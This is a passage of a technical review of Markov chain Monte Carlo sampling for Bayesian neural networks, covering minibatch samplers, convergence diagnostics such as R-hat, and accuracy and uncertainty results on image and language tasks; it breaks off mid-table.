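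Real minibatch noise is very uneven, and the bias can be large. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very different widths and uneven noise, the simple version had a squared bias of 0.245, which means its variances were wrong by about 70%. A correction called preconditioning rescales each weight by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its gradient noise, so that weights with noisy gradients move less. This reduced the squared bias to 0.038, a variance error of about 28%. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics and stochastic-gradient HMC had biases of about 0.185. The correction ignores correlations between the weights' gradient errors, because estimating all of them in a large network is infeasible.

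On large networks the rescaled version still diverged, so the final method, pSMILE, also controls the step size. Each step of the chain works as follows:

1. Take a minibatch, rescale its gradient, and update the direction and the weights.
2. Compute how much the total energy changed. Exact motion would conserve it, so the change measures the numerical error.
3. Compare this error with a Gamma distribution fitted to recent errors. If it exceeds the 98th percentile, return to the previous weights and reset the direction.
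4. Reduce the step size by 2% if the error is in roughly the top 7% of the fitted distribution, and increase it by 2% if it is in the bottom 3%.

Step 3 keeps the chain from diverging. It resembles a rejection, but it uses a fixed threshold and, unlike the Metropolis rule, does not preserve the posterior. On a ResNet-18, leaving it out reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

On three small regression tasks, pSMILE without the step-size control was clearly worse than MILE when both took the same number of steps. When both made the same number of passes through the data, it came close, with log predictive densities of 0.633 against MILE's 0.665 on the aircraft-noise task and 2.018 against 2.204 on predicting the energy use of buildings. Minibatching therefore did not reduce the number of passes on these small problems, but it helps with data sets too large for full-batch gradients.

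### The largest runs

Sommer, Diao and colleagues sampled a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used ensembles of eight members for the ResNet and four for the transformer. The table gives log predictive density (LPD) and accuracy on the test images.

| Method | ResNet-18, LPD | ResNet-18, accuracy | Transformer, LPD | Transformer, accuracy |
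|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% | −0.986 | 76.88% |
| Cyclical Langevin dynamics | −0.258 | 91.40% | −0.782 | 76.38% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.291 | 91.04% | −0.784 | 75.78% |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.35% | −0.771 | 77.32% |

Every sampler improved on the deep ensemble's log predictive density. On the ResNet, the cyclical sampler was ahead of pSMILE by less than the variation between repeated runs. On the transformer, two of the three samplers were less accurate than the deep ensemble, and pSMILE's lead in accuracy was about 17 test images. The transformer scores are the best from each sampler's grid of step sizes. With a step of 0.20 instead of 0.15, pSMILE's log predictive density fell to −1.059, below the deep ensemble's.

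Sommer and Rügamer's position paper gives ResNet-18 scores of −0.26 for pSMILE and −0.30 for the deep ensemble, which are the eight-member results in the table, rounded. With one chain, pSMILE scored −0.355 with 88.58% accuracy, against −0.439 and 85.41% for one trained network.

The largest network in which every weight was sampled was a convolutional network with 73 million weights, which Paulin and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. They trained it for 30 epochs, including eight of weight averaging, and then sampled for 60 epochs. The table gives averages over four runs, each with a single chain.

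| Method | Accuracy | Log predictive density | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 87.34% | −0.548 | 0.0150 |
| Weight averaging | 89.43% | −0.562 | 0.0138 |
| SMS-UBU | 89.79% | −0.309 | 0.0054 |

The gain in accuracy over weight averaging is smaller than the variation between runs, but the probabilities improve by a large margin. Both baselines are single networks, so the experiment does not show how SMS-UBU would compare with a deep ensemble at this size. Paulin and colleagues point out that their accuracy is slightly higher than the 89.64% that Izmailov and colleagues obtained with HMC over 60 million epochs. But they used a network with about 270 times as many weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about the samplers.

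The network also used batch normalisation, so the chain's target is not strictly a Bayesian posterior.

### Sampling part of a language model

In the Llama 3 experiment, Duffield and colleagues sampled 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights, all in the last attention layer. They ran ten parallel chains of stochastic-gradient HMC for 20 epochs on science textbooks. They then gave the model 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, in English and in Samoan, a language absent from the training text.

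They used AUROC to measure how well the model's uncertainty distinguished the two languages. AUROC is the probability that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty here is the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the sampled networks.

| Method | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English statements |
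|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without further training | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| Gradient descent, one network | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| One chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Gradient descent does best on the last measure, the loss when predicting the missing English words. Its loss is lower by 0.20, somewhat more than the 0.14 standard deviation between gradient-descent runs. A user who only wants the best predictions on familiar text would have no reason to sample here.

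The ten chains were much better at recognising the unfamiliar language, but the experiment did not compare them with an ensemble of ten networks trained by gradient descent. Such an ensemble would also disagree more on strange inputs, so the results do not separate the effect of sampling from the effect of having ten networks.

### Does sampling cost about as much as training?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that MCMC's reputation for needing 10 or 100 times as much computation is out of date. They want researchers to turn to exploring the posterior and managing the samples.

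The published runs mostly support the claim about compute. Sampling the ResNet-18 took about 10% longer than training it. Each chain ran for 15,000 steps with minibatches of 512 images, or about 154 epochs, and the researchers kept 100 samples from it. The SMS-UBU runs spent twice as many epochs on sampling as on training. Sampling a small language model with 10.8 million weights took 2.6 times as long as training it.

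The comparison with a deep ensemble is less favourable to sampling than it looks, because the chains need compute on top of the training. Training eight ResNets and running eight chains takes about 2.1 times the compute of training the ResNets alone, so a fair comparison would use a deep ensemble of about 17 members, which the table above does not include. On the small aircraft-noise task, Sommer and Rügamer gave the deep ensemble the larger compute budget, and sampling still did better. It is not yet known whether this holds for networks with millions of weights.

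Tuning adds further runs. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that stochastic-gradient samplers are highly sensitive to step size, batch size and noise level. On the small language model, which learned to write dialogue from Shakespeare's plays in modern English, stochastic-gradient HMC achieved the best perplexity of any method, 4.26 (lower is better), but with a step ten times as large its perplexity was 10.9. pSMILE's best perplexity was 4.30, and it scored 4.45 at the same larger step. Its advantage on this task is that it tolerates a badly chosen step size. Its designers suggest running short chains with step sizes spanning three or four orders of magnitude, starting near the final learning rate of the training run.

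### Chains that stay near their starting points

The main objection to these methods is that a short chain from a trained network explores only the neighbourhood of that network. SMS-UBU deliberately keeps the chain close by penalizing distance from the trained weights. This penalty adds a precision of 50 to the prior's precision of 1. A weight that the data do not constrain therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{51}=0.14$ instead of 1, so its samples cover about a seventh of its range under the posterior.

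The penalty also makes a short run practical. With the friction and step size of the 73-million-weight run, a chain's position in an unconstrained direction decorrelates after about two epochs. Without the penalty, this would take about 55 epochs, nearly the length of the whole run.

The epistemic uncertainty from the single chain on Llama 3 scored 0.17, far below chance, because the chain's samples disagreed less about Samoan text than about English. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one mode and collected nearly identical networks.

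Most evidence that a chain can cross between modes comes from easy cases. One pSMILE chain visited all parts of a test distribution with 25 peaks, but the density between neighbouring peaks was about 38% of its maximum. This corresponds to a loss barrier of only about 1, far lower than the barriers a large image data set can produce.

Running more chains helps, although pooling them does not give each mode its correct weight. The ResNet-18 results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having several starting points. Compared with one trained network, sampling around it improved the log predictive density by 0.08, training eight networks without sampling by 0.14, and doing both by 0.18.

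Sommer and Rügamer accept that a chain in a high-dimensional network stays within a local region. They respond by running many chains in parallel from optimised starting points, and they judge the method against other practical approximations instead of the exact posterior. Paulin and colleagues' results on FashionMNIST give this argument some support. With the same starting points and number of epochs, ordinary and cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC, which targeted the whole posterior, predicted worse than the chains that a penalty kept near their starting points.

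## Checking whether the chain has converged

A chain that stays near its starting network can still have a steady loss and good predictions, so neither shows that the chain has reached the posterior. Convergence tests can detect some chains that have not converged, but they cannot prove that a chain has.

### What a chain converges to

A Markov chain converges to a distribution, so the weights keep moving after convergence instead of settling at a point as they do under gradient descent. If a single weight has a standard normal posterior, gradient descent moves it to 0 and leaves it there. A chain that starts at 10 and follows the rule $w\leftarrow0.9\,w+\sqrt{0.19}\,z$, where $z$ is fresh standard normal noise, has an expected position of $10\times0.9^t$ after $t$ steps, which takes 44 steps to come within 0.1 of zero. Those steps are the burn-in. After that, the chain is practically stationary,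 meaning that its distribution no longer changes with time, but the weight keeps wandering, mostly between −2 and 2.

Successive states of this chain are also strongly correlated. The effective sample size of $N$ states is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between states $k$ steps apart. Here $\rho_k=0.9^k$, the sum is 9, and 19 states are worth one independent draw.

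To choose a burn-in for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), Izmailov and colleagues discarded increasing amounts of the start of each chain and scored the samples that followed, both individually and in averages of 100 per chain. On the IMDB film reviews the scores showed no trend, so ten iterations would have been enough. On CIFAR-10 the scores rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations, and they discarded 50 on both data sets. Level scores give only a lower limit on the burn-in, because a chain stuck in one region also produces them.

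### Comparing chains with R-hat

Gelman and Rubin's R-hat, from 1992, compares several chains that started in different places. Choose a number $\psi$ to monitor, such as one weight or the probability that the network gives to "dog" for one test image. Run $M$ chains and keep $N$ samples from each. Let $\bar\psi_m$ be the mean of chain $m$ and $\bar\psi$ the mean of all the samples. The variance within chains, $W$, and the variance of the chain means, $V$, are

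$$W=\frac{1}{M(N-1)}\sum_{m,n}(\psi_{mn}-\bar\psi_m)^2,\qquad V=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m(\bar\psi_m-\bar\psi)^2 .$$

The version that Izmailov and colleagues used is

$$\hat R=\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+V}{W}-\frac{N-1}{MN}.$$

Suppose two chains have 100 samples each, and the "dog" probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain, so $W=0.01$. If the chain means are 0.70 and 0.72, then $V=0.0002$ and R-hat is 1.02. If they are 0.70 and 0.80, then $V=0.005$ and R-hat is 1.74.

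R-hat can also be high because the chains have converged but are too short. Their means differ by chance, with a variance of about $W/N_{\text{eff}}$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size of one chain. With three long chains, R-hat is then about $1+4/(3N_{\text{eff}})$ on average, so a value of 1.1 is typical of converged chains that each have an effective sample size of only 13.

Papamarkou and colleagues cite older advice to stop sampling once R-hat is below 1.1, and newer advice to run at least four chains and require R-hat below 1.01. The 2021 study used a limit of 1.1, which a commenter in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics program Stan, called relatively loose. But Stan reports the square root of a variance ratio, and the formula above has no square root, so the study's limit is about 1.05 on Stan's scale. That matches the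 limit the commenter attributed to the documentation of Stan's R interface, though it is still looser than 1.01.

### The diagnostics of the 2021 study

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every predicted test probability and for every weight. About 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had low values, but some reached about 60 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on IMDB, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over the weights.

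The researchers concluded that HMC mixes surprisingly well in function space. Since one chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, they inferred that the posterior contains connected regions in which the networks make varied predictions. Results on a small regression problem supported their conclusions, as two chains on a network with three hidden layers of 100 units gave almost identical predictions and error bands.

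In a less reassuring test, they compared the averaged predictions of two CIFAR-10 chains with the predictions of the third. The most probable class was the same for 94% of the ordinary test images and 86% of the corrupted ones. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, but a user who ran one chain instead of another would get a different answer for about one ordinary image in seventeen.

R-hat was bad for some predictions as well as for the weights. Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the study, pointed out in the Stan discussion that it would have been bad only for the weights if equivalent arrangements of the hidden units had been the sole obstacle. He was still surprised by how close the variation within chains came to the variation between them.

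### Why tests on weights mislead

Because hidden units can be arranged in equivalent ways, R-hat for a weight can be large even when the chains agree on every prediction. Suppose two chains hold the same pair of units in opposite order, so a weight has a mean of 3 in one chain and −1 in the other. With a standard deviation of 0.5 within each chain and 100 samples per chain, R-hat for that weight is 49.

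Sign flips have the same effect. Papamarkou and colleagues plotted one output weight of a nine-weight network in two chains. The weight settled near 8 in one chain and near −8 in the other, and stayed there for the rest of the 110,000 iterations.

R-hat can also be close to 1 for weights that the chains have not explored properly. Hoffman notes that randomly reordering the hidden units after each iteration is a valid MCMC move, since it leaves the posterior density unchanged. This would give every weight in a layer the same distribution in all chains and bring R-hat close to 1, but the chains would have found no new functions. R-hat is also close to 1 for weights that barely affect the output, because they follow the prior in every chain.

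In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) distinguish chains that have settled in different modes from chains that mix badly everywhere. They compute R-hat for each pair of chains and link the pairs whose value is below a threshold such as 1.05. Chains that explore the same mode form a linked group.

They tried the method on a model of how a drug spreads from the blood into two other compartments of the body. Swapping the rates of the two compartments leaves the predicted concentrations unchanged, just as swapping two hidden units does. Ordinary R-hat for the swapped rates was between 8 and 18. The graph showed that three chains had one arrangement and five had the other. Pairwise R-hat within each group was at most 1.007, so both groups had mixed well.

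The paper includes no neural network example. Hidden units can be rearranged in so many equivalent ways that a graph built from weights would probably leave every chain unconnected to the others. Building the graph from predictions makes more sense for a network.

### Starting a chain at an exact sample

R-hat fails when all the chains make the same mistake. Piccioli and colleagues get round this with a test that supplies one exact draw from the posterior. Its first three steps produce the data and the starting point, and the last two check the sampler:

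1. Choose any training inputs.
2. Draw the weights of a "teacher" network from the prior.
3. Generate a label for each input from the teacher, using the likelihood.
4. Start one chain at the teacher's weights and another at the usual starting point.
5. Plot a quantity such as test error for both chains and note when the curves merge. The burn-in of the second chain is at least that long.

The teacher's weights are an exact posterior sample because the procedure draws weights and labels together. Suppose there are only two weight settings, A and B, equally probable under the prior, and one training example. A gives it the label 1 with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.3. In 1,000 repetitions, the label 1 comes from A about 450 times and from B about 150 times. The teacher is therefore A in about 75% of the repetitions with label 1, which matches the posterior probability of A given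 that label.

Piccioli and colleagues compared their test with others, using their Gibbs sampler on a small network. One of the other tests uses the fact that each component of the gradient of the log posterior averages zero under the posterior. For the chain that began with every variable at zero, the tests gave these lower limits on the burn-in:

| Test | Lower limit on burn-in |
|---|---|
| Average gradient is zero | 20 sweeps |
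| R-hat close to 1 | 60,000 sweeps |
| Test error merges with the teacher's chain | 100,000 sweeps |

The R-hat in this table compares the chain with the one that started at the teacher, so it also relied on an exact sample. Without that sample, R-hat failed to detect that the two chains with random starts were stuck. Once both reached the same plateau, at a test error of about 0.001, R-hat between them dropped to nearly 1 and stayed there. Their error curves were also flat, so a stationarity check would have passed them too.

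The test doesn't work on real labels, so on the MNIST digits Piccioli and colleagues had to rely on the error curve levelling off. One could keep the real images and label them with a network drawn from the prior, but a ResNet drawn from the usual prior puts nearly all images in the same few classes. The posterior given those labels may therefore be much easier or harder to sample than the real one.

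### Checking for a bias that all chains share

A minibatch sampler has the same bias in every chain, so R-hat can be 1 even when the samples are wrong. The zero-gradient test can also miss this error, because samples from a Gaussian with too large a variance still have an average gradient of zero.

A related identity does respond to the variance. Integrating by parts shows that, for a posterior proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$ over $d$ weights,

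$$\mathbb E\big[w\cdot\nabla L(w)\big]=d .$$

One check is to average $w \cdot \nabla L(w)$ over the chain's samples, where $w$ is the vector of $d$ weights. If the chain samples $e^{-L(w)/T}$, this average is $Td$, so dividing it by $d$ gives the temperature. For a ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights, an average of 324,000 would mean that the chain is running at a temperature of 1.2. Each evaluation needs a full-batch gradient, but if the posterior were Gaussian, a single sample would give the temperature to within about 0.3%. The check can miss an error that affects only a few weights, because it sums over all of them, and a chain confined to one mode will usually pass.

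### Do large regions get their due weight?

About four years after the 2021 study, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq rejected its results in a blog post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. He argues that Bayesian updating is the best possible use of the data, so a true model average should generalise at least as well as a network trained by gradient descent. He understood the study to have found that the average generalises worse, and concluded that the sampler had failed.

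Bushnaq guesses that the chains jumped rapidly between low-loss regions and spent too little time in the large ones. In his view, simple functions that generalise well occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones, so neglecting large regions would hurt the predictions. He adds that good agreement in function space cannot rule this out, because the posterior is a distribution over weights, and R-hat was much worse for the weights.

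On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the HMC average had an accuracy of 89.64%, compared with 83.44% for gradient descent. On corrupted images, their average accuracies were nearly equal, at 70.91% and 71.04% respectively, and gradient descent was ahead only when the corruption was strong. Bayes' rule does not guarantee the best predictions on corrupted images, because the model does not account for the change in distribution.

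The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, because HMC with an accept-or-reject test satisfies detailed balance. If region A holds 90% of the posterior probability and region B the other 10%, a chain that leaves A with a probability of 1% per iteration must leave B with a probability of 9%. It therefore stays about 100 iterations at a time in A and 11 in B. Frequent jumps would quickly give both regions the right weight.

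Rare jumps between regions can hide a failure to converge. At these rates, a chain of 240 samples would visit each region only about twice, and the chains would differ considerably in how long they spent in B, which R-hat might detect. If jumps were a hundred times rarer, each chain would probably stay in the region where burn-in left it. If all three chains were in B, they would agree with each other, and nothing in their output would show that they had missed 90% of the posterior.

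Bushnaq is right that an R-hat near 1 for the predictions does not prove that the chains sample large regions in proportion to their posterior probability. His remedy, good mixing in weight space, is stricter than necessary, because the model average needs only the right distribution over functions. It would not be proof either, because chains that have all missed the same region would also agree on their weights.

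Counting the chains in each region doesn't show how much probability that region holds. Gu and colleagues ran eight chains on a distribution with two equal peaks, and five settled on one peak and three on the other.

Differences in accuracy between the 2021 chains on some corrupted images suggest a modest failure to converge. Izmailov and colleagues concede that it is always possible that most of the posterior lies in regions the sampler cannot find. Hoffman wrote that he was not sure anyone had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width network.

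Hoffman also offered a conjecture about why missing some regions of the posterior may do little harm. He pictures the posterior of a large network as a shell of finely veined marble, where the shell is the set of weights at a typical distance from zero under the prior, and the veins are the weights that get nearly all the training examples right. If the veins are fine and evenly spread, a chain that follows only some of them may sample much the same functions as one that follows them all. He expects this to hold much better for large networks than for small ones.

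### Predictions from chains that have not converged

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that sampling is worthwhile even without convergence. They ran ten chains of 110,000 iterations with each sampler on each small data set and discarded the first 10,000 iterations of each chain. The table gives R-hat for all the weights jointly, the average effective sample size per chain, and test accuracy. In the last row, ten chains could exchange states.

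| Task and number of weights | Sampler | R-hat | Effective samples out of 100,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin species, 29 | HMC | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% |
| Hawk species, 29 | HMC | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98.0% |
| Diabetes, 27 | HMC | 1.0001 | 718 | 80.4% |
| Noisy exclusive-or, 9 | HMC | 13.87 | 25,448 | 74.8% |
| Noisy exclusive-or, 9 | Ten chains exchanging states | 2.29 | 4,083 | 87.6% |

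The bird results support the argument. R-hat was far too high to indicate convergence, yet the predictions were nearly perfect. Averaging networks drawn from the prior gave only 36% accuracy on penguins and 29% on hawks. Plots of individual weights show chains switching between regions that mirror each other around zero, as expected from sign flips.

The argument fails when the modes correspond to different functions, as they did in the exclusive-or experiment. HMC had by far the largest effective sample size there and the worst R-hat, because each chain moved freely within its own mode but stayed in it. Two chains that the researchers plotted each learned about half of the correct labels, and their predictions for the other half remained highly uncertain. Letting the chains exchange states raised accuracy by 13 points, so better mixing did improve the predictions.

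Accuracy is also a lenient test, and most people sample to measure uncertainty. Papamarkou and colleagues give only single examples of uncertainty estimates. One unconverged chain gave reasonable probabilities for the correct label: 0.975 for a point well inside its class's region and 0.527 for a point near the boundary.

Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*. They predicted Boston house prices with networks of 752 and 5,852 weights and ran four chains per sampler, each starting from a differently trained network. Their baseline was the No-U-Turn sampler, the version of HMC that chooses its own trajectory length. They compared it with two samplers that move the weights continuously and change direction at random times. ZigZag moves every weight at constant speed and reverses the direction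 of one weight at a time. Boomerang moves the weights along ellipses around a Gaussian fitted at the starting network.

On the small network every sampler converged, with R-hat at most 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400, apart from one variant of Boomerang. On the larger network the results differed:

- The No-U-Turn sampler converged.
- The ZigZag chains agreed with each other, with R-hat at most 1.04, but their effective sample size was only 70 to 170. The researchers do not claim full convergence for them.
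- The Boomerang chains stayed close to the networks they started from.

The Boomerang runs show that a failure to converge can distort the uncertainty estimates while barely changing the typical error. In the main benchmark, averaged over five splits of the data, Boomerang's typical error on the larger network was 2.75, close to the No-U-Turn sampler's 2.73. But its 90% prediction intervals contained only 82% of the true prices, compared with 89% for the No-U-Turn sampler. The standard errors of these percentages are two to three points, so the gap is probably real. All the trained networks had underestimated the noise in the prices, and the Boomerang chains moved only part of the way towards the noise level that the other samplers reached.

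The ZigZag chains gave a milder version of the same result. After a million gradient evaluations, their test error was close to its final value, but the estimated noise level was still drifting. Someone who monitored only the test error would have stopped before the intervals could be trusted.

### What to run, and what each check leaves open

The checks below are roughly in order of the extra computation they need.

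| Check | What to look for | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss, the prior or noise scales and the test score over time | No trend after burn-in | A chain stuck on a plateau or in one mode |
| Effective sample size of the predictions and scales | At least a few hundred | Modes that the chain never visited |
| Average of $w\cdot\nabla L$ over a few samples | Close to the number of weights | Errors in a few weights, and missing modes |
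| R-hat for test predictions, from four or more chains with very different starts | Below 1.01 on Stan's scale | A region that all the chains missed, or a bias they share |
| The same R-hat on corrupted or unusual inputs | Values as good as on ordinary inputs | Disagreement on kinds of input that nobody tried |
| R-hat for each pair of chains | One linked group | Wrong weights for the modes, if there are several groups |
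| Teacher-student run with the same network and inputs | Test error merges with the teacher's chain | A longer burn-in on the real labels |

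## How good the predictions and their uncertainty are

Convergence checks compare chains with one another, but users mostly want to know how often the model average is right and whether they can trust its stated confidence. The most complete evidence is still a 2021 study in which Izmailov and colleagues tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on photographs, film reviews and small regression problems. HMC predicted better than every method they tried that needed less computation when the test data resembled the training data, but it did worse than most of them on corrupted images.

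### Disagreement between the sampled networks

In regression, the uncertainty from noise in the data and the uncertainty about the weights simply add up. Suppose each sampled network $s$ predicts a mean $\mu_s$ and a noise variance $\sigma_s^2$ for a new input. The variance of the model average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y^*)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\sigma_s^2+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S(\mu_s-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

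The first term is the noise, and the second is the disagreement between the networks. If three networks predict house prices of 200, 210 and 250 thousand dollars, each with a noise standard deviation of 10, the noise variance is 100 and the disagreement adds 467. The standard deviation of the prediction is therefore 24, compared with 10 for any single network.

The sampled networks should disagree most where training data are missing. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with 120 training points in three separate clusters. The networks made similar predictions near the points and more varied ones farther away, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of their average prediction. In a similar test, *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found that a deep ensemble captured the uncertainty between clusters less well than HMC did.

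### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

The main comparison used a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues also measured how close each method's predictions were to HMC's, using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which the two methods give the same most probable class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. If HMC gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" and another method gives 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation for that image is 0.2.

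| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| Gradient descent, one network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Langevin sampling with minibatches | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
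| Variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |

Each row averages three runs. The HMC row compares each chain with the other two combined, so it indicates how closely we can expect even a very good sampler to match HMC.

HMC beat the single network by 6.2 points, and the deep ensemble beat it by 5.1. Most of the gain came from averaging networks from different random starts, which does not require a Markov chain. HMC's 1.2-point lead over the ensemble is well outside the variation between runs, but its 0.3-point lead over Langevin sampling is not, even though each HMC chain made about 2,000 times as many passes through the data.

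HMC also had the best log predictive density on CIFAR-10, and it led on both measures on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

### What the baseline leaves out

The score of 83.44% is low for gradient descent because the experiment excluded the methods that usually make it work well on images. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues introduced this family of networks and reported 91.25% test accuracy for a ResNet-20. They trained it on all 50,000 images, using batch normalisation and randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. This single conventionally trained network beat an average of 240 HMC samples by 1.6 points, and it has to be run only once per prediction.

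The two results differ in the number of images and the type of normalisation as well as in augmentation, so the gap does not measure the effect of augmentation alone. The comparison without augmentation is the right one for judging what posterior averaging does to a fixed model. For choosing a method to classify photographs, the relevant comparison is with gradient descent using all its usual techniques, including augmentation.

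The choice of network can matter more than either. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* reports 95.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single Wide-ResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network. Variational inference over all its weights lowered accuracy to 94.69%. Treating only the output layer and the last block as uncertain left accuracy almost unchanged and gave a better log predictive density, −0.168 against −0.187 for the ordinary network.

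The 2026 minibatch samplers that beat deep ensembles on a ResNet-18 also beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation on that network, according to Sommer and Rügamer.

### Calibration

On CIFAR-10, the single network trained by gradient descent was strongly overconfident, while all the other methods tended to be underconfident. Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated. HMC had better accuracy and log predictive density than they did but was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of around 0.05.

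Averaging itself pushes confidence down. For any set of networks, the largest class probability of the average is at most the average of the networks' largest probabilities:

$$\max_k\frac1S\sum_s p_{sk}\;\le\;\frac1S\sum_s\max_k p_{sk}.$$

Averaging the predictions of networks that disagree lowers confidence. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and another gives the reverse, their average gives each 0.5. Averaging usually also raises accuracy, as it did here. It therefore makes well-calibrated networks underconfident, but it can correct overconfident ones, which may be why an ensemble of overconfident trained networks ends up well calibrated.

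The total variation in the table reflects such differences in confidence as well as differences in the predicted class. Gradient descent, deep ensembles and variational inference all gave more confident predictions than HMC. The minibatch samplers' distribution of confidence was closer to HMC's, with Langevin sampling slightly less confident than HMC.

### Regression and film reviews

Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on five small regression benchmarks from the public UCI repository: concrete strength, yacht resistance, Boston house prices, building energy use, and naval propulsion. They used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and two outputs, the predicted mean and standard deviation. They randomly split each data set 20 times into 90% training and 10% test data, and ran one chain per split with 90 samples after burn-in.

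HMC matched or beat every baseline on every data set, often by a large margin. On Boston house prices, its typical error was slightly higher than that of two approximations built from the path of gradient descent, but its log predictive density was much better. The baselines did not include a deep ensemble, so these results show that sampling can predict better than single networks and approximations that need less computation, but not that it beats averaging the predictions of separately trained networks.

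Sampling did better in the benchmarks in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, which included ensembles of ten networks. The benchmarks covered regression networks of about 700 weights and a ResNet with 76,106 weights.

On the IMDB film reviews, averaging the predictions of 1,200 HMC samples from three chains gave an accuracy of about 87%. HMC had higher accuracy and log predictive density than all the baselines, and similar calibration. The chains also agreed best on this task, so it gives the clearest evidence that averaging over the posterior itself helps.

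### Recognising foreign images

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns every image to one of the ten, even a photograph of something else. Ideally its confidence is low on images of other things, so that a program can flag them. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by mixing CIFAR-10 test images with images from CIFAR-100 or from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They scored each image by the probability of its most likely class and compared the methods by AUROC, the measure used in the Llama 3 experiment.

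| Foreign images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC detected out-of-distribution inputs from CIFAR-100 about as well as the ensemble did, and it was somewhat better at detecting house numbers. ODIN and Mahalanobis, which are designed specifically for this task, were far better than both at detecting the house numbers.

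*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* repeated the test with the HMC samples released by the 2021 study and added a third set of foreign images, the general photographs of Tiny-ImageNet. On these, the ensemble did slightly better than HMC, with an AUROC of 0.859 against 0.849. The largest difference appeared with networks trained on CIFAR-100, where HMC recognised house numbers as foreign with an AUROC of 0.858 and the ensemble scored 0.545, hardly better than guessing. When the foreign images were other photographs, the two scores differed by at most 0.003. HMC's advantage therefore seems to depend on the foreign images looking very different from the training data.

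### How closely cheaper methods match HMC

On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles and Langevin sampling agree with HMC almost equally well, and stochastic-gradient HMC with cyclical step sizes agrees with it more closely than either. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian prediction better than variational inference does. None of these approximate methods reached the 94% agreement between HMC chains, and the researchers warn against judging true Bayesian networks by their results.

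A more recent sampler has nearly closed this gap. *Learning to Explore* replaces part of the update rule in stochastic-gradient HMC with two small neural networks. It tunes these networks on simple image collections, such as handwritten digits and clothing, by choosing the settings that give the model average a low validation loss. It then applies the sampler to the 2021 setup without tuning the networks further. The sampler's most probable class matched HMC's on 94.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.0% for a deep ensemble and 91.0% for a cyclical sampler. On CIFAR-100 the figure was only 77.1%, though still the highest of the three.

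### Corrupted images

Under covariate shift, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, for instance because a camera is noisy or out of focus. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. Many people expected Bayesian averaging to help under covariate shift, because it combines the predictions of many networks that fit the training data.

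Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC's accuracy, averaged over 16 corruptions and all intensities, was 70.9%, about the same as that of a single network trained by gradient descent. Variational inference reached 75.4%, the deep ensemble 77.0% and Langevin sampling 78.8%. HMC also had a poor log predictive density on most corruptions, so its lower confidence did not make up for its extra mistakes.

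The 2024 comparison gives the accuracy at each intensity, again with the released HMC samples:

| Method | 1 (mildest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
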